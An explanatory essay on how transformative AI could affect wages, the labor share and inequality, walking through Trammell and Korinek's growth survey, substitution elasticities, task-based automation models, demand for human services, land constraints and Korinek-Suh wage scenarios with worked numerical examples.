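# Wages, the labor share and inequality under transformative AI

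## What the labor share is, and what Trammell and Korinek's survey asks

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's total income that people receive for working. Most of the rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, computers, software and other produced assets. A small remainder goes to the owners of land and other natural resources. For most of the industrial era the labor share in rich countries moved little, and economists built much of growth theory around that stability. Advances in artificial intelligence have led some economists to ask whether it can last. If machines come to do nearly all the work that people now do, workers might receive a far smaller share of income, though their pay might either rise or fall. The distribution of income would then depend heavily on who owns the machines.

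A smaller share does not have to mean lower pay. One identity connects the two:

wage = output per worker × labor share

The wage here is average pay per worker, adjusted for inflation. If an economy produces $100,000 per worker and has a labor share of 60 percent, the average worker earns $60,000. Suppose automation triples output per worker to $300,000 and halves the labor share to 30 percent. The wage rises by half, to $90,000, while owners' income per worker rises much more, from $40,000 to $210,000. If output per worker had only doubled while the labor share halved, the wage would have stayed at $60,000, and with any smaller gain in output it would have fallen.

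US figures for the end of 2025 show this pattern on a small scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labor share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. It put the share at 53.8 percent, the lowest in the series at the time, even though hourly pay had risen 1.3 percent over the year after inflation.

### Substitutes and complements

The labor share can rise or fall as firms add machines, depending on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when capital becomes one percent cheaper relative to labor.

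When the elasticity is below one, capital and labor are gross complements. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on Philip Trammell's newsletter, illustrates this with hammers and hands. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, hands become more valuable. The return on each hammer falls faster than the number of hammers grows, so the hammer owners' share of income shrinks. When the elasticity is above one, capital and labor are gross substitutes. Additional machines stay useful, so the return on each falls more slowly than their number grows, and the owners' share rises. Perfect substitutes are the limiting case, in which a machine replaces a worker at a fixed rate however many machines there are.

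The table shows a worked example in which the labor share starts at 60 percent and the capital stock doubles while the workforce and technology stay fixed. The second column gives the substitution parameter ρ, which growth models often use in place of the elasticity and which equals one minus the elasticity's reciprocal.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Return on capital relative to the wage | Labor share afterwards |
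|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | −1 | falls by three quarters | 75% |
| 1 (the borderline, called Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | falls by half | 60% |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 0.5 | falls by 29% | 51% |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | does not change | 43% |

The same pile of machines can therefore raise the labor share by 15 points or cut it by 17.

### The Kaldor facts

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run and the labor share stays roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that both patterns follow if capital and labor are complements and labor is the scarce one.

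People save part of what the economy produces and turn it into machines, so capital grows along with output. The number of workers does not respond to output in this way, so labor becomes the scarcer input and limits production. Inventors therefore profit most from techniques that let each worker do more. Since the Industrial Revolution, such techniques have let each worker in the developed world do about 2 percent more each year. A workforce of 100 can do the work of 102 after one year and 104 after two. Capital grows at the same pace as this effective workforce, so the shares of income going to capital and labor stay constant. Since the average wage equals the labor share times output per worker, a constant labor share means that wages rise as fast as output per worker.

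*Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the fact that most innovations save labor as evidence that labor is the bottleneck. An economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same work would gain ten times as much from a 1 percent improvement in the robots as from a 1 percent improvement in the workers. If labor were not the bottleneck, inventors would therefore concentrate on getting more out of capital.

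The Kaldor facts need not always hold. Growth was much slower before the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek see no reason to rule out that it could speed up again.

### The survey

Trammell, at Stanford University, and Anton Korinek, at the University of Virginia, are economists. The first version of *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* appeared in 2020, with a subtitle describing it as a guide to a "vast range of possibilities" for growth, wages and the labor share. After the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a new version as a working paper in October 2023, Trammell and Korinek revised it in September 2025. They published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

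In the 2023 abstract, Trammell and Korinek called AI transformative if it might break one or both of the Kaldor facts. Their 2025 revision instead defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. The newer definition is more useful because it specifies a cause. Economists then have to derive a collapse in the labor share from a model, and readers can check which assumptions the derivation needs.

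The survey puts many earlier models into one notation and asks two things of them: under what conditions AI would end the era of steady growth, and what would then happen to wages and to the shares of capital and labor. It treats the automation of production (machines that make goods, including more machines) separately from the automation of research and development (machines that improve technology), and then combines them. It has three main findings:

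- If AI makes capital a gross substitute for labor in production, growth speeds up dramatically and the labor share falls toward zero.
- Automating research alone has less certain effects, and might either set off explosive growth or leave growth bounded.
- Wages may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

The survey's claims are mostly about the long run, meaning where an economy tends once capital has had time to accumulate. It does not cover what happens to a laid-off worker over the next five years. Trammell and Korinek do not assign probabilities to their scenarios, though they close by calling them plausible "within decades or even years", which is a loose forecast.

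A later paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers the short run, which the survey leaves out, by modeling the years 2026 to 2030. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and the workers it displaces must look for jobs in other occupations. The paper traces GDP, the labor share, wages and unemployment under modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

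The survey leaves open whether wages would rise or fall and how income would be divided among people, as opposed to between labor and capital. It addresses the division among people only in a short discussion of skills and wage inequality and a paragraph near the end on the concentration of capital and the need for a policy response. Korinek seems to regard the subject as unfinished, since in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* he lists income distribution among the main questions of a research agenda he wrote with Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson.

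### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Capital and labor are still complements, according to the available estimates. Trammell and Korinek rely on a 2022 literature review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, who examined how publication bias and choice of method affect the results. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites another review, by Michael Knoblach and colleagues (2019), which covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The conclusion that capital does not easily replace labor held up well, at least for the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as one would expect if capital and labor are complements. The best-known dissenter is the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that the two have long been substitutes.

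All these estimates come from decades of data on past machines, such as looms, lathes and office computers. They are weak evidence about a machine that can do whatever a person can, and the elasticity could shift well before researchers measure the change.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested the idea that computing and AI would cross some boundary after which growth accelerates sharply, and concluded that such a point was not near. The published version of 2021 has six indicators:

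1. capital that is a gross substitute for labor
2. faster productivity growth
3. a rising capital share
4. a rising ratio of capital to output
5. a rising share for information capital in particular
6. more productivity growth that standard accounts miss

Trammell and Korinek report that work in progress by one of them extends the analysis to 2025 and leaves Nordhaus's conclusions standing.

Trammell, Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy now maintain a regularly updated version of Nordhaus's tests, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. It includes three of Nordhaus's indicators among its twelve. In July 2026 the team rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The neutral indicators included output growth and productivity growth. The team left out the elasticity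 of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. This omission matters because Nordhaus considered substitutability the key question.

One of the two "strong" ratings went to the capital share, but the rating does not indicate a break that began with modern AI. The team fits a trend to each series, in most cases from 1997 to 2019, and compares recent values with what it would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A share that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore earn the top rating. The team chose this method because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence in itself.

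The official US labor share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Bureau also found that hourly pay after inflation was 0.1 percent lower than a year earlier, so pay was no longer rising while the share fell, as it had in late 2025.

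A broader measure covers the whole economy by taking workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

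A drop of around ten points in a quarter of a century is hard to reconcile with Kaldor's second fact, at least in the United States. It is also hard to attribute to AI, because the share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the drop came long before chatbots (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). If capital and labor are complements, a growing stock of machines can't explain the drop by itself either, because more capital would raise labor's share. Economists disagree over how much of the drop to attribute to weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

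There is less evidence that isolates AI's own effect, and so far the effect looks small. Trammell and Korinek cite Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's 2025 study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, as finding that language models had brought only modest gains in productivity. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is close to the old long-run pace. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), thinks that the recent productivity gains predate AI.

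AI's effects are easier to see within particular jobs. In the studies Trammell and Korinek collect, AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers in coding, customer service, writing and legal analysis, but widened it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. These gaps are in what people produce, and their pay may not change in the same way.

Data that show little change are consistent with a technology that has small effects, but also with the early stage of one that has very large effects, partly because a small sector adds little to growth even when it is expanding fast. Suppose an automated sector makes up a tenth of a percent of the economy and doubles every year. It adds about a tenth of a percentage point to growth in its first year and less than a point in its fourth, which ordinary fluctuations would hide, but about three points in its sixth. In the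 modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. For the first few years, someone looking only at the national accounts could not tell the two cases apart.

GDP may also be a poor measure of technological progress. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technology could in principle accelerate enormously with little change in measured real GDP growth.

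How much we can infer from calm economic statistics depends on the route automation takes. If machines were beginning to build machines without people, the change should appear in supply chains. The Stanford team traces each dollar spent on a product back through its suppliers and calculates how much goes to capital; a figure of 100 percent would mean a production loop that needs no labor. For electronics the figure is flat or slightly falling, and the highest figure for any industry is below its level earlier in the century. This is fairly good evidence that self-replicating production has not begun. It is much weaker evidence about automated research, which could advance a long way inside a few companies before it affected the production of ordinary goods. Trammell and Korinek point out that theories based on automated research predict very little warning in economic statistics, so calm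 figures cannot refute them. Since such figures don't support these theories either, anyone who expects a sudden break has to argue for it from what AI systems can do and how the models work.

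## Whether the labor share falls toward zero

The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI makes machines gross substitutes for labor.
2. Machines can multiply as the economy grows, and the number of workers cannot keep up.
3. The labor share therefore tends toward zero.

Trammell and Korinek illustrate it with perfect substitutes, in which case total output is simply what the machines produce plus what the workers produce. Then

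labor share = BL / (AK + BL)

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, A the output of one machine and B the output of one worker. If machines and workers start out producing equal amounts, the labor share is 50 percent. After the machines have doubled in number ten times, with the same workers, it is about 0.1 percent. Nobody has to invent anything for this to happen, because part of what the machines produce is more machines. If inventors also raise A, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next, and the share falls faster still.

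The conclusion does not need perfect substitutes. Growth models commonly use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is the substitution parameter introduced earlier, a is a weight that sets the starting shares, and AK is effective capital, the number of machines times their productivity. Suppose AK and effective labor, BL, both start at 1, and the labor share starts at 60 percent, so a is 0.4. Effective capital then grows a hundredfold while effective labor stays fixed. At an elasticity of 2 (ρ = 0.5), the capital term rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × √100 = 4, while the labor term stays at 0.6. The labor share falls to 0.6/4.6, or 13 percent, and output rises to 4.6² (about 21) times its old level.

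| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 99% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 6.3-fold | 60% | 6.3-fold |
| 2 | 21-fold | 13% | 4.6-fold |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41-fold | 1.5% | no change |

At an elasticity of 2, owners' income rises 46-fold, ten times as much as the wage, but labor still receives 13 percent of total income. Effective capital would have to grow about 22,000-fold to bring the labor share down to 1 percent, compared with about 150-fold if capital and labor were perfect substitutes. At an elasticity of 1.1, a hundredfold increase would only bring the share down to 50 percent. Whether the labor share would approach zero within a human lifetime therefore depends on how far the elasticity is above one.

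### Whether machines become substitutes

Available estimates still put the elasticity below one, so the first premise is a forecast. Task-based models, which divide production into many tasks, show how it could come true even though two centuries of automation have left labor scarce and valuable.

Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019). In this model, tasks are gross complements, so the tasks the economy does least of hold back output. Machines or workers can do the automated tasks, but only workers can do the rest. When firms automate a task, its workers move to the remaining ones, where their work becomes more valuable because it relieves a narrower set of bottlenecks. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and capital keeps pace, wages grow steadily and the labor share can stay constant.

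This stops working when nearly all tasks are automated. Take an economy with 100 machines per worker, in which a machine and a worker do any automated task equally well and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. When machines do half the tasks, workers receive 99 percent of income. When machines do 90 percent, workers receive 55 percent of a much larger output, and the wage is nearly eight times as high. When machines do 99 percent, the labor share is 1 percent and the wage is about a quarter of its level when machines did half the tasks. So many workers crowd into the few remaining tasks that those tasks are no longer bottlenecks, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine. Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) showed that the economy can reach this point before full automation if firms automate tasks faster than they accumulate machines. With only four machines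 per worker, it would do so when machines do 80 percent of tasks.

The list of tasks also grows, and many people now do work that nobody did a century ago. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) presents a model in which new tasks can offset automation. People have the advantage in the new tasks, and researchers choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. The economy can then settle into balanced growth, but if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate everything.

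Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, object that this balance depends on assuming that new tasks favor people, when new tasks could equally well suit robots. In their model, the labor share still goes to zero when researchers have the same opportunities to improve people, robots and other machines, because the growing stock of capital makes improvements to capital at least as profitable as improvements to people.

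Trammell and Korinek have a more basic reason to think new tasks can only delay the outcome. Every task people will ever do draws on a finite set of physical and mental abilities. A machine that had them all could do a new task as soon as someone thought of it. New tasks do affect the timing, so anyone who just counts how many of today's tasks AI can do will probably underestimate how far off full automation is.

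Machines that can do everything might still cost too much to use, but Robin Hanson (2001) and Sasaki (2023) observed that rising wages would eventually make them worth using. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $3 million, and other equipment earns 10 percent a year. The robot has to save $300,000 a year to compete, so nobody builds it while the wage is $60,000. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, they reach $300,000 after about 81 years, and firms start building robots even though the robots have not improved. From then on, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. Trammell and Korinek infer that governments would struggle to steer technology permanently toward a labor share near today's. The argument depends on such robots being possible at some price and on wages rising until the robots pay for themselves.

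If AI automated only research, while factories and hospitals still needed workers, labor would remain scarce in production and would probably keep a positive share of income. But automated researchers would also speed up the development of machines that can do the remaining work, so this might not last.

### Whether machines can multiply without limit

The second premise depends on the fact that investors can keep buying identical machines, whereas people cannot duplicate themselves. People can acquire more skill, but Ray and Mookherjee assume that further training within an occupation becomes ever more costly.

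For the labor share to fall to zero, machines must also be able to make more machines without people. In one of Ray and Mookherjee's examples, a robot does ν times the work of a person, and making robots takes both equipment and work. Even with unlimited equipment, one unit of robot services can yield at most 2ν new units. If ν is above one half, robots can sustain their own numbers, and in a growing economy the labor share goes to zero. If ν is one half or less, firms never use robots and the labor share stays at 50 percent. The labor share can go to zero even where capital and labor are hard to substitute within each industry, so low measured elasticities of substitution do not rule it out.

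The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. Machines wear out, and people save only if the return pays them for waiting. Capital therefore grows without limit only if the return on one more machine exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, however many machines there are.

The earlier example with an elasticity of 2 shows how accumulation could stop. Suppose capital starts out worth three years of output, depreciation is 5 percent a year and savers want a 3 percent return after depreciation. The return before depreciation starts at about 13 percent and falls to the required 8 percent once capital has grown ninefold. The labor share then settles at 33 percent.

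Better machines would restart the process by raising the return. Albrecht argues that rapid progress also makes existing machines obsolete, perhaps taking another 20 to 30 percent a year off the value of advanced AI hardware, so investors would demand much higher returns. This objection is weaker than it looks, because hardware becomes obsolete when the same money buys a more productive machine a year later. Effective capital can therefore keep growing while each old machine loses value, and the obsolescence would end if progress stopped. Machines must still produce enough to replace themselves and reward savers. Machines that could do all human work cheaply would probably meet this condition, though the ease of substituting machines for workers does not guarantee it.

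Even unlimited growth in machines need not eliminate the labor share. Ray and Mookherjee stress that self-replicating capital can drive growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek combine this idea with consumer goods that require both capital and labor, with an elasticity of substitution between them of exactly one. Workers then always receive the same fraction of consumer spending. If that fraction is 60 percent and capital grows by 20 percent a year, consumption grows by 8 percent and wages grow with it. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it holds only at that exact elasticity. With a higher elasticity in consumption, the labor share would fall toward zero, and with a lower one, labor would still limit the production of consumer goods. The labor share may therefore depend more on what people want to buy than on whether building robots requires human labor.

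### Goods that need a person

Some goods are human-intrinsic, meaning that their value depends on a person having made or performed them. A robot might play every note of a concert perfectly and still not give the audience what it came for. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, contains a simple example of how even a mild taste for such goods could keep the labor share high. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction, or utility, is

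u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human services at most 1, so people could live well without any human services.

Prices are proportional to marginal utility, which is the satisfaction that one more unit brings: 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Multiplying each by its quantity gives relative spending. With L fixed at 1, the results are:

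| Machine-made goods (K) | Relative spending on machine-made goods | Relative spending on human services | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

As machine-made goods become abundant, their price falls faster than their quantity rises, so nearly all spending goes to people. The labor share falls until K reaches 1 and rises afterwards, so a decline early in automation would not rule out a recovery.

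Human services are also a luxury in this example. If the average person has 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 of human services, someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys none of the services. A very rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on them.

Standard growth models miss this possibility because of two simplifications. First, they usually have a single good, "output", which people can either consume or turn into capital at a fixed rate. Labor then keeps a high share only if it remains a bottleneck for building machines as well as for producing what people consume. Second, the models usually assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries.

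Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero, partly because human services would not be the only scarce thing. Beaches, minerals, historical artifacts and patented products could also take a growing share of spending. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent, so performers have no obvious initial advantage.

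Other goods may stay valuable however many of them there are. In a war, the size of an army matters relative to the enemy's. If the larger force nearly always wins, an extra robot soldier can remain as valuable as ever, and military spending could grow to dominate the economy. In a lawsuit, by contrast, extra lawyers might add little once both sides have made their best arguments.

Some people may also always want to buy more, whether they are utilitarian philanthropists creating happy artificial minds or people paying for more years of life. In a conversation hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, his co-author on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argued that such people would save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth, so their tastes would determine the capital share. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, answered that the great industrialists of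 the past built libraries with their fortunes. Trammell thinks fortunes dispersed because their owners died and left them to foundations or careless heirs, which might happen less often if people lived much longer.

Human services also take time to enjoy. Trammell changes the utility function to (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L, where L is now the fraction of time a person spends on human services and N is the quality of machine-made goods. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, the person is better off spending no time on human services, even if they are free. For example, someone who prefers driverless taxis would not choose a human driver just because the ride was free.

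Trammell's most persuasive reply is that new products can draw spending away from existing ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their income on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers' share of income is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink similarly fell from more than 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 to less than 20 percent today as rivals multiplied. In US data, Joachim Hubmer (2023) found that richer households spend more of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, but technology has more than offset this and the labor share has fallen.

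These comparisons are evidence against assuming a fixed list of machine-made goods. They are less informative about goods that people value because a human provides them, and Trammell grants in the Forethought essay that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch better chess programs.

### Care, teaching and other human services

Looking only at performers may understate how much human work will stay in demand. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that a "relational sector" will last, and that it also includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend more on services they value partly because a human provides them. Imas accepts that the labor share may shrink but does not expect it to reach zero.

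Part of the evidence comes from past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attributed more than 75 percent of these shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was larger for things such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, compared with 21 percent more for an AI-generated print.

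Trammell replied under Imas's essay that the rich have probably spent more on human performers than the poor have since the Dark Ages. People have since become hundreds of times richer without spending a noticeable share of their income on performers, because new products kept appearing. We therefore can't infer much from billionaires' purchases today about what ordinary people would buy if they became equally rich in a world with many more machine-made goods. Imas can fairly answer that care and education are much larger than performance, and that the sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

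That figure does not measure a preference for people, since patients may see a human doctor only because no machine can yet do the whole job. Measuring the preference requires knowing how much more they would pay for a person if a machine did everything else equally well. Imas told Patel that nobody has these data, and proposed asking consumers to compare a fully automated service with one in which a person still does a single task, such as delivering a diagnosis. Until someone collects such data, findings about art prints are only weak evidence about nursing, and estimates of the size of a lasting relational sector are mostly guesswork.

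Trammell also distinguishes a labor share of zero from two outcomes that would affect most people's place in the economy in similar ways. First, the share might settle below 5 percent. At 5 percent, the average wage would match today's only if output per worker were twelve times as high. Second, the share might stay higher because a few top entertainers earned enormous sums, while everyone else's wages kept shrinking as a fraction of GDP. Concerts could produce this result because, as Ray and Mookherjee note, a live performance might reach an ever larger audience. A nurse or a teacher can attend to only a few people at a time, so the same labor share would support far more workers if consumers spent their money on care instead of top entertainers.

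## Whether wages rise or collapse

Wages could rise even with a labor share near zero if output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek tabulate the long-run possibilities. Their rows on automated production are below, where "land" means any fixed factor.

| Case | Growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect gross substitutes, no land | keeps accelerating | falls to zero | soar |
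| Perfect substitutes, no land | keeps accelerating | falls to zero | stagnate |
| Machines build machines, but consumer goods need both capital and labor (Cobb-Douglas) | keeps accelerating | ambiguous | soar |
| Imperfect gross substitutes, with land | faster but steady | falls to zero | ambiguous |
| Perfect substitutes, with land | faster but steady | falls to zero | fall to zero |

The table assumes that inventors turn to improving machines once labor is no longer the bottleneck. If they also kept making workers more productive, wages in the case without land would grow even if machines could perfectly substitute for workers.

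When capital and labor are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output, more machines cannot lower the average wage. An extra machine earns its owner what it adds to output. If it lowers the return on existing machines, whatever their owners lose goes to workers, because owners and workers together receive all of output.

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade, and total pay for the existing workers rises, although those who compete most directly with immigrants may lose. Robots that are perfect substitutes for human workers are like immigrants with the same mix of skills, so wages stagnate. With an elasticity of 2, the hundredfold increase in capital in the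 previous section raised the wage 4.6-fold.

Wages also soar in the Cobb-Douglas case, because workers keep a fixed fraction of rapidly growing consumer spending.

### When land is scarce

Machines and workers both need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek write output as

output = F^s × W^(1 − s)

where F is the combined contribution of machines and workers, W is the fixed supply of land, and s is the share of income that does not go to landowners. Suppose that all progress improves machines, so that F grows while the number and skills of workers stay fixed. Working with more machines raises the wage in proportion to F^(1 − ρ), where ρ is the substitution parameter. Crowding on the same land lowers it in proportion to F^(s − 1). Together,

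wage ∝ F^(s − ρ)

so wages rise only if the non-land share, s, exceeds ρ. If land receives 5 percent of income, ρ has to be below 0.95, which means an elasticity of substitution below 20. If land received 20 percent, the elasticity would have to be below 5.

A land share of 5 percent therefore poses little threat to wages unless machines are nearly perfect substitutes for workers. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, wages would rise about ninefold while output rose a hundredfold. Under perfect substitution, the same rise in output would lower wages by about a fifth. Output would have to rise about 500,000-fold to halve them. Even under perfect substitution, progress that helped workers and machines equally would hold wages steady.

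Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent today and not rising appreciably. They add that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. But if resources turned out to be gross complements to everything else, their share would eventually climb toward 100 percent, and land would be a much greater threat to wages.

### How better robots can lower wages

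Even without land, wages can fall if progress improves only one use of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which investors can buy either robots that work alone or equipment that people use, such as trucks. When robots become more efficient, investors move money out of equipment until the remaining equipment earns as much as robots do. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and their wages fall.

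In this model the wage is proportional to B × A^(−α/(1 − α)), where B is workers' own productivity, A is the efficiency of robots, and α is equipment's share of income in the sector that employs people. If α is one third and firms already use robots, doubling the robots' efficiency reduces each worker's equipment by about 65 percent and the wage by 29 percent. In that case, wages rise only if workers' own productivity grows more than half as fast as robot efficiency. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress in robot efficiency labor-depleting.

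### The race between automation and capital

The survey's table describes where wages end up, and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes how they get there. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can.

They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, roughly the amount of computation a machine needs to do each one. Walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes far more computation than adding up numbers. The limit on how complex a task machines can do rises exponentially, as computing power has.

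The tasks are gross complements, as in the previous section's task-based model. Automating another task raises output, which pushes wages up, but it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. The second effect dominates once few tasks remain. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, the wage rises until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then falls about 85 percent by the time they do 91 percent.

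Saving works against the crowding, since more machines make the remaining human tasks valuable again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If some tasks always remain for people, the long-run result depends on how fast firms automate the rest. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give:

| Remaining tasks that firms automate each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
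|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none, after a collapse |

Faster automation thus helps workers up to a point. The growth rates are so high because a unit of capital in the calibration eventually produces half its own value every year. The table's overall pattern is therefore more useful than its exact numbers.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with a labor share of 66 percent:

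| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of remaining tasks each year, without end | grow at roughly 2 percent a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | a rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

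The 5-year and 20-year figures come from a May 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, which would put full automation between 2028 and 2043. In both AGI scenarios, the wage ends up equal to the return on a unit of capital. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, this leaves the wage about 64 percent below its starting level, where it stays while output grows by 18 percent a year. General technological progress, which these simulations leave out, would raise the wage.

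Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust, because automation has raised wages in this way for centuries. They are more skeptical about the final level. Economists can't separately observe how productive workers are and how much weight their work has in production, so different pairs of values fit today's data equally well. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling both leaves today's output and wages unchanged but quadruples the wage after full automation, which would turn the 64 percent loss into a gain of about 40 percent. The simulations show that wages could collapse, but they are poor evidence of how far they would fall.

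When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed factor, such as land, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. The fixed factor limits how much capital people find worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation even though some tasks always remain for people.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

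Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. He is a Yale economist who joined the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic in May 2025. He assumes that AI will be able to do any work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if, without more of it, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning growth can continue without more of it. He suggests hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

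Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. People can still do this work alongside machines, and they earn the value of the compute they save. If replacing an engineer for a year would take compute that could otherwise produce $80,000 of output, the engineer earns $80,000. People in supplementary jobs that firms have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because firms would automate any job that paid more.

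If all work is a bottleneck, the labor share is simply

labor share = H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute needed to replicate all its workers. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for the computers an economy might eventually have. Ten billion brains would add up to 10^28, so the labor share would be practically zero.

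Restrepo argues that average wages would still be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, the move would benefit the economy. But if markets already use everyone efficiently, no such gain is possible, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones.

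The formal result compares wages with those in an economy without compute, which are much lower than today's. Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this result, because the wage in their model is the same after full automation as it would be if machines could do nothing. Today's workers earn more than that because they work with machines that cannot yet replace them, and the wage collapse removes this advantage.

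In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly argue that workers might not gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

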